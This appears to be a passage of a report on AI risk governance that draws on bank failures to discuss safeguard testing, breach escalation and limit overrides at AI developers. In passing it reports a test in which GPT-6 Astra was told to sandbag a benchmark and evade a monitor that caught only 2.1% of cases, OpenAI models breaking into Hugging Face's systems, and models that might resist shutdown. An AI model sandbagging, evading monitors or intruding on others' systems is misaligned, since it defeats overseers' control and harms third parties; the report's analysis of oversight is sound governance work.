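A rule this strict also produces false alarms. Safeguards with a true failure rate of 1%, half the limit, would get through 150 attempts without a failure only about 22% of the time. The company can reduce these false alarms by running more tests or building safeguards much better than the limit requires. Both options cost money, but if the board relaxes the rule instead, the public bears more of the risk that the true failure rate is above the limit.

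The limit's wording must specify that each test represents a whole attempt, in which an attacker may try many prompts over several days. If staff applied the 2% to single prompts, an attacker who tried 100 unrelated prompts would have an 87% chance of getting through. The wording must also require the attempts to be independent, because if all 150 are small variations on one trick, they amount to little more than a single test.

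The result also depends on the accuracy of the experts' 1% estimate. If the true chance that an unimpeded attempt succeeds is 10%, the safeguard-failure limit falls to 0.2%, and staff need about 1,500 tests without a failure to support it. A company that kept using 2% could be running a biological risk of 1 in 250 a year, four times the board's allowance for all hazards together, while every internal report showed it within its limit. Further safeguard tests would not reveal the mistake, because they don't measure how often unimpeded attempts succeed.

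Stricter risk appetites soon become impossible to verify in this way. The sample statement allowed a 1 in 10,000 chance of an incident with more than 50 deaths. With the other assumptions unchanged, verifying that limit would require 1,500 clean tests, and verifying the limit of 1 in 1,000,000 for more than 1,000 deaths would require 150,000. To meet such a limit, a developer would have to reduce the other factors too, for instance by giving only vetted laboratories access to dangerous biological abilities. It could also add a second safeguard. Two safeguards that each fail 2% of the time would both fail in 0.04% of attempts if their failures were unrelated, but a trick that defeats one filter often works on a similar one.

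The Financial Stability Board also asks banks to consider how risks interact. Adding up the shares for each hazard gives a safe ceiling on the total risk even when the hazards are related, because the chance of at least one disaster is never greater than the sum of the separate chances. But one method of defeating the filters could put the company over its biological and cyber limits on the same day. The board should therefore know which limits depend on the same safeguard.

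### Why AI measurements are weaker than a bank's

A bank can compare its market-risk model's forecasts with its actual gains and losses each day, and may learn within months that the model is too optimistic. AI developers have no such record for catastrophes, so they depend on tests, which often understate the risk.

A capability test shows what one group of testers got a model to do in the time they had. Others may get more from the same model with better prompts, additional software or more computing power per answer, so OpenAI treats a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do. A limit needs an upper bound, and Campos and colleagues want developers to design tests that provide one, with testers who try as hard as real attackers would. A company can also leave a safety margin by setting its threshold well below the level of capability that worries it.

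Safeguard tests have the same weakness. In the worked example, the testers must resemble the two groups a year who make a serious attempt. Contractors with a week and a list of known tricks may resemble a casual amateur more than a patient group with a trained biologist. If so, running 1,500 tests with them would give a precise estimate of how often amateurs get past the safeguards, rather than how often serious groups do. Hiring a few dozen highly skilled testers would probably be better, even with a wider margin of error.

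Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. If a company sets a threshold at 60% and every new model later scores 98%, staff can still use the benchmark to confirm that a model is over the threshold, but not to measure how far over it is or decide whether last year's safeguards are still enough. OpenAI uses some of its tests to rule out that a model has reached the next tier. Once a model passes them, staff have to rely on slower and more subjective evidence, such as trials by outside experts. A board can reduce this problem by requiring a harder replacement before scores approach the maximum.

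For some dangers, nobody has a usable number. OpenAI says that it cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and it describes its approach to harmful manipulation as exploratory. The Frontier Model Forum says that autonomous behaviour by AI systems has no historical precedent and that there is no established way to assess it.

Banks face similar difficulties with reputational risk, and the Financial Stability Board says that limits on such risks should still be measurable, if only through a qualitative assessment. In practice, an outsider should be able to answer yes or no when asked whether the company has met the limit. A board could replace "The model must remain under human control," which is too vague to check this way, with "In the past 90 days, staff from outside the product team have shut down every running copy in a drill." A failed drill would clearly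 breach the limit, though a successful one would not prove that the company could shut down a model that resisted.

### Silicon Valley Bank's changed assumptions

A well-chosen limit is still useless if managers can get back within it by changing how they measure risk. *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review, describes how Silicon Valley Bank did this with two kinds of risk before it failed on 10 March 2023.

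Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, according to the Federal Reserve's chapter *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*. It put much of its customers' money into bonds that would not mature for ten years or more. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

Such a bank is vulnerable to rising interest rates, because existing bonds lose value when newer ones pay more. Banks measure this danger in two main ways. One estimates how a change in rates would affect interest income over the next year. The other estimates how it would affect the economic value of equity, which is today's value of everything the bank owns minus today's value of everything it owes. The income measure showed Silicon Valley Bank gaining from higher rates, while the long-term measure, economic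 value of equity, showed it losing.

The board's risk appetite statement contained only the income measure, and applied it only to a gradual fall in rates of one percentage point. It therefore set no limit on the risk that later ruined the bank. Lower-level policy set an inner and an outer limit on the long-term measure, but the Federal Reserve found that the bank had exceeded these limits on and off since 2017. Between September 2020 and October 2022, it was over them most of the time. The board's risk committee received reports of the breaches, but the reviewers found no evidence that the full board knew of them.

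In April 2022, managers responded by changing the model to assume that customers would leave their deposits at the bank for longer. This lowers the calculated loss when interest rates rise. For example, a hypothetical bank has $90 million of deposits and $100 million of bonds that lose about 6% of their value when rates rise by one percentage point. If the deposits behave like two-year debt, the value of what the bank owes falls by about $1.8 million, so the bank is $4.2 million worse off. If managers assume that the deposits behave like five-year debt, the value of what it owes falls by $4.5 million and the calculated loss shrinks to $1.5 million, even though the bank owns the same bonds.

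Silicon Valley Bank based the change on a consultant's study and its own analysis, but the Federal Reserve considered this support poor. Deposits had arrived only recently, the bank had little historical data, and rising rates give customers a reason to move their money sooner. Managers were also removing hedges that protected the bank against rising rates. The new assumption brought the bank back within its limits only briefly, because rates kept rising and deposits moved into accounts that paid interest.

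Something similar happened with liquidity, the cash a bank can raise quickly. From July 2022, the bank repeatedly failed its own test of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals. At the end of August, it was about $18 billion short of what it would need in a 30-day crisis. In October, managers changed two of the test's assumptions. One change cut the amount required by about $8 billion and the other by about $5 billion. The reviewers could not establish the managers' intent, but called changing assumptions "not an appropriate way to restore compliance with limits".

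Two weeks before the failure, the bank also dropped the long-term measure from its annual report without explanation, according to Bloomberg Law's *SVB's 10-K omitted voluntary risk metric it had used for a decade*. On 8 March, the bank announced it had sold $21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the day after.

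The long-term measure had given several years of warning, so the limit was sound. Obeying it might not have saved the bank, because the run was faster than any before it and the Federal Reserve blamed several causes, including its own slow supervision. Still, smaller losses on the bank's bonds would have given depositors less reason to panic. JPMorgan had also lowered its reported risk by changing a model, in 2012.

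An AI developer could do the same more easily, because its assumptions rest on weaker evidence. In the worked example, one safeguard failure in 150 attempts puts the company over its 2% limit. If managers found an expert who thought that an unimpeded attempt had a 0.5% chance of success instead of 1%, the limit would double to 4% and the company would no longer be in breach. The new estimate might be right. To make such a change visible, the written limit should include its assumptions, and staff should report results under both the old and new limits for some time after any revision. A bank can at least test its assumptions against actual results, although Silicon Valley Bank did not do this for its interest-rate model. In November 2022, supervisors told the bank that its simulations were unreliable because they had predicted rising interest income while actual interest income was falling.

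### Two readings of OpenAI's framework

Ambiguous wording can make it impossible to tell whether a limit has been breached. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the dispute that followed.

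The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework with GPT-5.3-Codex. The group read the framework as requiring safeguards against deception, sabotage of safety research and hidden abilities in any model with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place. It replied that they were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, which it believed the model lacked. OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report published with the model.

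The same release passes under one reading and fails under the other. The dispute also mattered legally, because a California law in force since January requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

OpenAI may well have intended the narrower reading from the start. But it explained that reading in the report released with the model, so outsiders could not tell whether it had settled the question before it knew the model's test results. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, did not find the original wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before releasing the model, which is a fair criticism whichever reading is correct.

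Better wording would have solved only part of the problem, because OpenAI admitted that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project doubted that these could rule out the ability, since an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led rankings for completing tasks autonomously. A limit that applies only when two conditions are met needs a usable test for each, and it should include a rule for inconclusive results. OpenAI says it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out. A written rule requiring this would have narrowed the argument to the evidence about autonomy.

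A company can check a limit for gaps in its wording with little effort. Before the board adopts the limit, two people who did not write it can apply it separately to several hypothetical models. If they disagree about which models breach it, the wording needs revision.

### Perplexity as an industry-wide limit

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit that seems to avoid both ambiguous wording and reliance on expert opinion. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki wanted all developers to use perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text it has not seen, and a lower number indicates a better model. A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely options.

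*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that OpenAI has privately tracked its models' perplexity since at least 2019. Since GPT-3.5, it has tested them on internal computer code that it keeps out of their training. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, known as the loss. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems when the loss reached about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

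Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree not to pass a first limit until their methods for monitoring AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. In Campos and colleagues' terms, perplexity would be the risk indicator and the monitoring milestone would be the control indicator. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called on 30 November for a series of such limits, with safeguards required before each step up.

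One strength of the proposal is that developers can measure perplexity throughout training, and because it improves fairly regularly with computing power, they can predict when they will approach a limit. A common ceiling would also weaken the argument that a company may take a risk because its competitors are already taking it. The Financial Stability Board's warning against copying peers does not really apply, since the companies would be binding each other and not just matching one another's current practice.

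Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December and published Anthropic's own loss figures. He pointed out that the companies' figures are not comparable because each company tests its models on its own code. Repetitive or plainly written code is easier to predict, and this effect matters a great deal when a loss difference of only 0.23 separates GPT-3.5 from models that solve open mathematical problems. An outside body could test every model on the same secret text. It would also have to correct for differences in how developers divide text into fragments, for example by measuring the loss per character.

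Kaplan's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that capping pretraining alone would lead developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Perplexity describes a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that score well and can add a lot of ability. Two of OpenAI's earlier models, GPT-4o and o1, have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. Banks have long had the same problem with limits on a single measure, because traders look for positions that the measure does not capture.

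Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has an interest in which measure the industry adopts, but the comparison between GPT-4o and o1 supports Kaplan's point regardless. Kaplan also raised the possibility of placing outside evaluators inside the companies, whereas neither of OpenAI's essays provides for outside checks. OpenAI also has not published a way to convert a given loss into a probability of harm, so a board could not derive the limit from its risk appetite. Perplexity would probably work better as an amber level, which requires a company to test the finished model more thoroughly, than as the red limit that determines whether the company may proceed.

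## Escalating a breach to the board

In the worked example, one safeguard failure in 150 attempts put the developer over its limit. At first only the testers know this, and the result has to reach people with the authority to act. Banks have had written rules for escalating breaches for more than a decade, and an AI developer could adapt most of them.

### What bank rules require

The Financial Stability Board sets out who must tell whom about a breach, but it gives no specific deadlines, only words such as "promptly". One reporting route goes through the chief risk officer. Another goes through the chief financial officer, who must tell the chief executive, and the board "if appropriate", about breaches that endanger the bank's finances. The second route helps if the chief risk officer has misjudged the danger. The board must hold the chief executive accountable for timely escalation, and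 supervisors should regularly discuss breaches with the bank.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, gives more detail in its 2014 heightened standards (12 CFR 30, Appendix D). A covered bank needs a process for identifying breaches and sorting them by how badly they affect the bank, and protocols for when and how to inform the board, unit managers, independent risk staff, internal audit and the OCC. Each protocol must require a written description of how the bank resolved the breach or will resolve it. The bank must also set consequences that reflect the size, frequency and recurrence of breaches. The OCC lets each bank set its own deadlines for reporting breaches.

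The OCC wrote these standards for banks with at least $50 billion in assets and kept the power to apply them to smaller banks that are unusually complex or risky. In December 2025 it proposed raising the threshold to $700 billion, which would leave only the largest national banks covered.

Under CPS 220, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority's risk management standard, a bank or insurer must notify the regulator of a significant breach of its risk management framework as soon as practicable, and within ten business days of becoming aware of it. A newer standard on operational risk, CPS 230, allows only 72 hours for incidents likely to have a material financial impact or to disrupt critical operations. A flawed framework may take months to cause a loss, whereas a failed payment system harms customers at once. A safeguard failure in a model used by millions of people is more like the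 payment failure, so ten business days would be far too long. The board should also hear of a breach before the regulator's deadline, since the board has to decide what the company will do.

### From detection to closure

An AI developer could turn these rules into an eight-step procedure: detect, confirm, grade, contain, notify, decide, cure and close. The times below are illustrative. The developer is the one from the worked example, whose limit allows its safeguards to fail in at most 2% of serious attempts to get help with a biological weapon.

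A developer can detect a breach through scheduled tests, automated monitoring or reports from staff. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that monitors training and tests in which the company's most capable models use tools. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity for every fragment of text it generates and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects concerning activity. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

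Those 30 minutes begin only when the monitor detects something. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which staff told GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to do badly on a coding benchmark on purpose and evade detection. The first layer of the production monitor caught 2.1% of these cases. The model was following instructions, and OpenAI found it less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions in other tests. Even so, a breach can go unnoticed for a long time, so a breach report should state both when the breach began and when someone noticed it.

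Risk staff from outside the product team then have 24 hours to confirm the result. They check that the testers recorded the failure correctly and used the same safeguards that customers get. They are not allowed to discard the batch and run another 150 attempts, because repeating the test makes it more likely that weak safeguards will pass by chance. Safeguards that fail 2% of the time have a 5% chance of getting through one batch without a failure, but a 39% chance of getting through at least one batch in ten.

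The fair method is to count every attempt. Suppose the written procedure allows one extension of 150 attempts, and these produce no further failure. The total is then one failure in 300, the upper bound falls to 1.6%, and the developer is back within its limit. A single extension barely weakens the test, since safeguards with a true failure rate of 2% would pass about 5.5% of the time instead of 4.8%. The developer treats the breach as real until staff finish the extra attempts.

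The chief risk officer grades the breach on the same day. The Financial Stability Board focuses on whether a breach puts the whole institution at risk of exceeding its appetite, which the developer can calculate. After one failure in 150 attempts, the true failure rate could plausibly be 3.1%. The yearly biological risk would then be 2 × 0.031 × 0.01, or about 1 in 1,600. The board accepted 1 in 1,000 for all hazards together. If the other hazards currently add 1 in 3,000, the total is about 1 in 1,050 and the developer is just within its appetite. If they use their full allowance of 6 in 10,000, the total is about 1 in 820 and the developer has exceeded it. The grade should also rise if the harm is irreversible, as when an attacker obtains dangerous instructions and still has them after the developer repairs the filter.

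Containment has to start before the breach is graded. When OpenAI's monitor flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, which is sensible when a needless pause wastes some computing time and a missed attack may do permanent damage. In the worked example, staff on duty would, within hours, limit detailed help with biology to vetted laboratories while the rest of the service continued. They would not need permission to impose this restriction, but they could not lift it by themselves.

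The chief risk officer next notifies the chief executive and the chair of the board's risk committee in writing, within 24 hours for a serious breach and within two hours for a severe one. Both deadlines run from the first alert, so that a slow investigation does not delay the notice. The message includes the limit, the measured result, how long the breach has lasted, and what has stopped and what is still running. The chief executive can add comments but cannot hold the message back. If the breach involves the chief risk officer's own conduct, the head of internal audit sends it. Legal deadlines for reporting incidents to public authorities are separate from these deadlines.

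The risk officer and the committee then decide whether to keep the restriction, tighten it or consider an exception to the limit. For a severe breach, the committee meets within 72 hours. If nobody decides in time, the restriction stays.

To cure the breach, a named manager repairs the safeguard by an agreed date and describes the repair in writing, as the OCC requires of banks. Staff then repeat the whole test, because attackers can vary the trick that succeeded and blocking it alone is not enough. Since the safeguard has changed, staff can start a new count. Someone who did not work on the repair checks the results and closes the breach. Internal audit later examines a sample of closed cases to see whether staff graded and reported them correctly.

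### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Staff at Credit Suisse detected breaches early, but the bank's leaders did not learn of them until it was too late. The law firm Paul, Weiss investigated the case for a special committee of the bank's board and reported in July 2021.

Archegos Capital Management, Bill Hwang's private investment firm, made large bets on a few companies' shares through swaps. Under these contracts, Credit Suisse paid Archegos when the shares rose, and Archegos paid Credit Suisse when they fell. The bank bought the shares itself to cover its side, so it would lose money if they fell sharply and Archegos could not pay. It held a deposit, known as margin, as protection, but in 2019 it had agreed to accept only 7.5% on Archegos's swaps. An 8% fall in the shares before the bank could sell them would use up that deposit.

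Credit Suisse had a limit of $20 million on its potential exposure to Archegos, an estimate of what the bank could lose if Archegos defaulted in bad market conditions. The estimate was over $200 million by April 2020 and above $500 million by August. Risk staff saw these figures. A committee of senior managers that reviewed risky clients discussed Archegos in September, but did not discuss it again until March 2021.

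In February 2021, Credit Suisse asked Archegos to accept margin that would rise with the risk of its portfolio. Archegos put off the discussion and cancelled calls. The bank's contract allowed it to demand more margin at short notice, but it did not. Instead, in mid-March, the bank paid Archegos $2.4 billion, mostly gains on the swaps, and then let the client add about $1.5 billion of new positions. Archegos defaulted on 26 March, and Credit Suisse, which had earned roughly $16 million from Archegos in 2020, lost about $5.5 billion.

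Paul, Weiss found no fraud. The most senior executives of the investment bank and the risk department learned how serious the exposure was only in the week of the default. Everyone below them who knew of the breaches could assume the committee was dealing with the problem, but the committee had set no deadline for reducing the exposure. The bank imposed no halt while it negotiated, so Archegos's positions kept growing.

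An automatic rule would have removed much of this discretion. If any breach of more than twice a limit had gone to the board's risk committee after 30 days, directors would have heard about Archegos by the end of May 2020, ten months before the default. They might still have done nothing. Staff may have believed that the $20 million limit was too low for such a large client, but then someone should have asked for a higher one and defended the request, which would also have brought the exposure to senior attention.

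### Reporting routes at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI developers have parts of this procedure. Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, issued in October 2024, gave staff an anonymous way to report possible noncompliance to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Noncompliance is broader than a breach and includes small lapses, such as a set of tests finished three days late, which Anthropic disclosed when it issued that version. The officer investigates reports, takes corrective action if they are justified, and updates the board on substantial cases and overall trends. Reports about the officer's own conduct go to a director instead.

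Anthropic's board receives quarterly updates, a reasonable interval for spotting trends. If boards relied on quarterly updates alone, however, directors could learn of a serious breach almost three months late. Urgent cases need a separate route with a deadline of hours or days.

The route in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has more stages. The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, and company leadership (the chief executive or a delegate) decides. If a risk develops rapidly, staff can request a fast-track review, and the group's chair coordinates an immediate response with leadership. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

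The advisory group has less independence than a bank's chief risk officer should have. Leadership appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms, and OpenAI states that leadership can make decisions without the group's participation. The framework does not require the group to alert the board committee directly, and it sets no deadline for leadership to do so. The committee can request any report, but it has to know about a problem before it can ask about it.

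Employees provide another check because they can report suspected violations under a separate policy, and OpenAI promises to track and investigate these reports. They can also request a summary of a model's test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. This lets them compare the group's advice with what the company did and raise a concern if they differ.

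### GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026

OpenAI's route came under pressure when Astra, then still in development, did unusually well in tests of hacking ability. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can find unknown flaws and build working attacks on many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's earlier models had reached at most High, the tier below.

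A later post dates the finding to 7 August itself. The difference is only a few hours, but a company with a two-hour reporting deadline would need to agree on when the finding occurred.

OpenAI paused internal work on its Astra model except where the work met stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. Automated systems monitored Astra whenever it acted as an agent, including in training. A White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said OpenAI had voluntarily told the US government that it planned to delay the release.

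By 18 August, OpenAI was running some Astra training and testing under the new requirements, but a significant number of workloads remained paused. It was moving safety and alignment work to the more secure environments first. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns.

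Fortune also noted that the framework had committed OpenAI to a pause once a model reached the Critical threshold. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the two-week pause came after a July incident in which OpenAI models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and was needed to harden OpenAI's training infrastructure. The pause is therefore weak evidence that the threshold worked. The stricter requirements for Astra and the monitoring of all its tool use are better evidence, because OpenAI ties both directly to the finding of 7 August.

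On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra and kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. On 1 September, it announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and, in the same post, that the model's safeguards were sufficient for release. It released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. A limited set of organisations received access first, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

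The evidence for designating Astra as Critical was strong but left some doubt, and OpenAI chose to be cautious. In OpenAI's trial, Astra took 29 hours to break into a browser, but experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. In tests by Irregular, an outside security company, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the previous model. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

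### Breach or working threshold

Whether OpenAI was in breach depends on whether it kept developing Astra without the safeguards that the Critical threshold requires. Under the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The framework contained no such standard, because OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached that level. The update was still pending on 18 August, eleven days after the finding, when Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the plan for it.

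On a strict reading, all development of Astra should have stopped on 7 August until OpenAI had specified the Critical standard. Some training and testing continued, which would be a breach on that reading.

OpenAI could reply that the instruction to halt did not apply until 1 September, because before then it had only failed to rule out the threshold. This defence is weak because the framework also requires additional safeguards during development for models that the company only forecasts will reach Critical, and because a company that could wait for certainty would have a reason to test slowly. A better reply is that the controls announced on 7 August were the missing standard, so any work that met them could continue. But on 18 August, OpenAI wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements over the preceding weeks, so it seems to have developed at least part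 of the standard while work on the model continued.

The threshold did much of what it was meant to do. Within a day of an inconclusive but worrying result, OpenAI restricted valuable work and told the public. But OpenAI appears to have set the standard in the same weeks that it wanted to finish the model, so outsiders cannot tell whether Astra met a demanding standard or OpenAI chose one it could meet quickly. A developer can avoid this doubt by writing the safeguards for the next tier as soon as a model reaches the current one, before anyone knows which product the rules will delay.

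### The board's absence from the public account

OpenAI's posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September do not mention the board, and neither does its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release. According to the preparedness chapter of the OpenAI system card, the company's leadership, informed by the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, decided that the safeguards were sufficient.

The public therefore does not know when the Safety and Security Committee learned of the finding, whether it heard before the White House did, or whether it reviewed the release or the restart of the large training run. Companies rarely publish what their directors discuss, so the committee may have been closely involved. But because the framework sets no deadline for informing the committee, outsiders cannot infer from the rules that anyone told it in time. OpenAI could answer most of these questions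 without revealing anything sensitive by publishing when it briefed the committee and what the committee decided.

### A specimen escalation table

The table below is for the imaginary company with the 2% safeguard limit. All times run from the first alert or test result. If the company is unsure which grade applies, it uses the more serious one. A breach moves up one grade if it lasts more than 30 days or happens again within a year, so a problem like Archegos could not stay at the same level for months.

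| Grade | Example | What stops | Who must know | Who decides | Who closes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Upper bound on safeguard failures is between 1% and 2% | Nothing | Chief risk officer, 2 days | Head of the product unit, 10 days | Risk staff |
| Lapse | A scheduled test is three days late | Nothing at first; new releases of the model after 7 days | Chief risk officer, 1 day; board committee, next quarterly report | Chief risk officer, 5 days | Risk staff |
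| Threshold reached or not ruled out | Model may be able to attack well-protected systems unaided | Any work on the model that lacks the next tier's safeguards, at once | Chief executive, 2 hours; committee chair, 24 hours | Board committee, 7 days | Board committee, after independent tests |
| Serious breach | Biological limit exceeded, total risk within appetite | Detailed biology help for unvetted users, 4 hours | Chief executive and committee chair, 24 hours | Chief risk officer, 72 hours; committee reviews within 7 days | Risk staff who did not make the repair |
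| Severe breach | Total risk may exceed appetite, or a model runs without required safeguards | The affected model or activity, 30 minutes | Chief executive and committee chair, 2 hours; full board, 24 hours | Board committee, 72 hours | Full board, after an outside assessment |

The company needs a named deputy for every person in the table, because alerts also arrive at night and during holidays. It should rehearse the whole escalation route at least twice a year, using an invented breach and giving responders no warning. In April 2025, OpenAI gave safety drills a lower priority in its framework and put more emphasis on continuous attempts to defeat its safeguards. Such attempts can reveal a weak filter, but the company still needs drills to check that the committee chair can be reached by telephone.

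## Overriding or changing a limit

Once a breach reaches the board's committee, the company can repair the safeguard, keep the restriction in place, or override the limit and proceed. Some overrides are sensible, because a limit set a year ago may no longer suit the business. But an override is also the easiest way to end a breach without reducing any risk.

### Four kinds of override

The developer in the worked example, whose safeguards failed once in 150 attempts, could override its 2% limit in four ways.

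A waiver would keep the limit at 2% but let the company run the model above it for a set time, perhaps three weeks while engineers repair a filter. The company could instead raise the limit to 4% permanently. It could also change the measure, for example by adopting a lower estimate of how often an unimpeded attempt succeeds. Or it could rewrite the policy so that the failure rate is no longer the deciding factor in decisions about the model, only one of the things considered.

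| Override | What changes | What the next risk report shows | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver | One exception, for a set time | A breach, with permission | Managers keep renewing it |
| Raised limit | The number | No breach | The limit follows whatever the company is already doing |
| Changed measure | The calculation | No breach, and apparently less risk | Directors take it for a technical detail |
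| Rewritten policy | The rule itself | Nothing to compare with the result | People who relied on the rule lose its protection |

The public faces the same risk on the day of the decision in all four cases. Only the waiver leaves the breach visible, so an unsure board should usually prefer it.

A board can also override its limits by stopping a release that meets all of them. This decision needs fewer checks than an exception, because if it is wrong, the company loses money and users wait longer for a useful product, whereas a mistaken exception may harm people who had no say in it.

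### When a higher limit is legitimate

Banks routinely raise limits, and the Financial Stability Board wants risk appetite frameworks to allow it. A business line with a good market opportunity may receive a higher limit if senior management, and the board where appropriate, approve it and the bank as a whole stays within its risk appetite. The bank can make room for the increase by cutting risk in another business line, transferring another line's unused limit, or increasing its risk capacity, for instance by raising capital.

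At the invented bank, management could cover the trading desk's $30 million overshoot by transferring $30 million of unused limit from a second desk that was using only half of its own. The bank's total risk appetite would stay the same, but the second desk's limit would fall by $30 million.

The AI developer's board allows a yearly risk of 4 in 10,000 for biological weapons and 6 in 10,000 for other hazards. After the failed test, the plausible risks were about 6.2 and 3.3 in 10,000. The board could similarly raise the biological limit to 6.4 and lower the limit for other hazards to 3.6. The safeguards could then fail in up to 3.2% of attempts, so the test result, with its upper bound of 3.1%, would comply.

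The case for this transfer is weaker than the bank's. The bank can check the second desk's positions to confirm that the desk has room to spare. The developer has spare room only if its estimates for cyberattacks and loss of control are right, and those are among its least reliable estimates. The board would also be choosing the new limit after seeing the test result that the limit has to accommodate. A request made before the test, with the same reasoning, would deserve more trust.

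### JPMorgan's London Whale

In early 2012, JPMorgan Chase raised risk limits and changed a risk measure within a few weeks, and then lost at least $6.2 billion. The bank's task force published its account in January 2013, and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed the decisions in a report that March.

The losses came from the Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits the bank had not lent out. One of its portfolios, run from London, held credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. The trader Bruno Iksil built positions so large that other traders called him the London Whale. According to the Senate report, the portfolio's net size grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012.

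The office measured its market risk mainly by value at risk, the daily loss that a portfolio should exceed on only about one day in twenty. The office's limit was $95 million. *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*, a teaching case, reports that the office exceeded this limit on four consecutive days in January. The excess also pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million.

Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, and John Hogan, the chief risk officer, approved a temporary increase in the bank-wide limit to $140 million, to last until the end of January. They did so because management expected a new model to produce a lower figure for the London portfolio, according to *CIO Task Force Update*, the task force's presentation to investors. The increase therefore depended on the model change, a second override that was already under way.

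The bank's Model Review Group, which was independent of the traders, approved the new model in late January. When the office began using it on 30 January, its reported value at risk fell from $132 million to $66 million, which put the office well within its limit even though it had sold nothing.

Part of the fall came from an arithmetic mistake. The modeller meant to measure how much a rate had moved by dividing the change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the correct calculation gives 10 divided by 105, or 9.5%, while the spreadsheet gives 10 divided by 210, or 4.8%. The task force concluded that the error probably halved the volatility in the model, and so lowered the reported risk. Staff also had to copy data between spreadsheets by hand.

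Breaches of other limits pointed to the same danger as the old model. Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a summary of the Senate report, describes another group of breaches that reached about 270% of the limit by February. Ina Drew, who ran the Chief Investment Office, agreed to raise the limit and wrote, "I have no memory of this limit." A different risk model indicated losses could total $6.3 billion, close to what the bank eventually lost, but one of the office's senior risk managers dismissed the figure as "garbage".

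The Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the office's limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012, nearly three a day. On 23 March, managers ordered the traders to cut back their trading, but the traders had already built up the vast majority of their positions. The bank returned to its old model in May, and its figure for the office's average value at risk in the first quarter rose from $67 million to $129 million.

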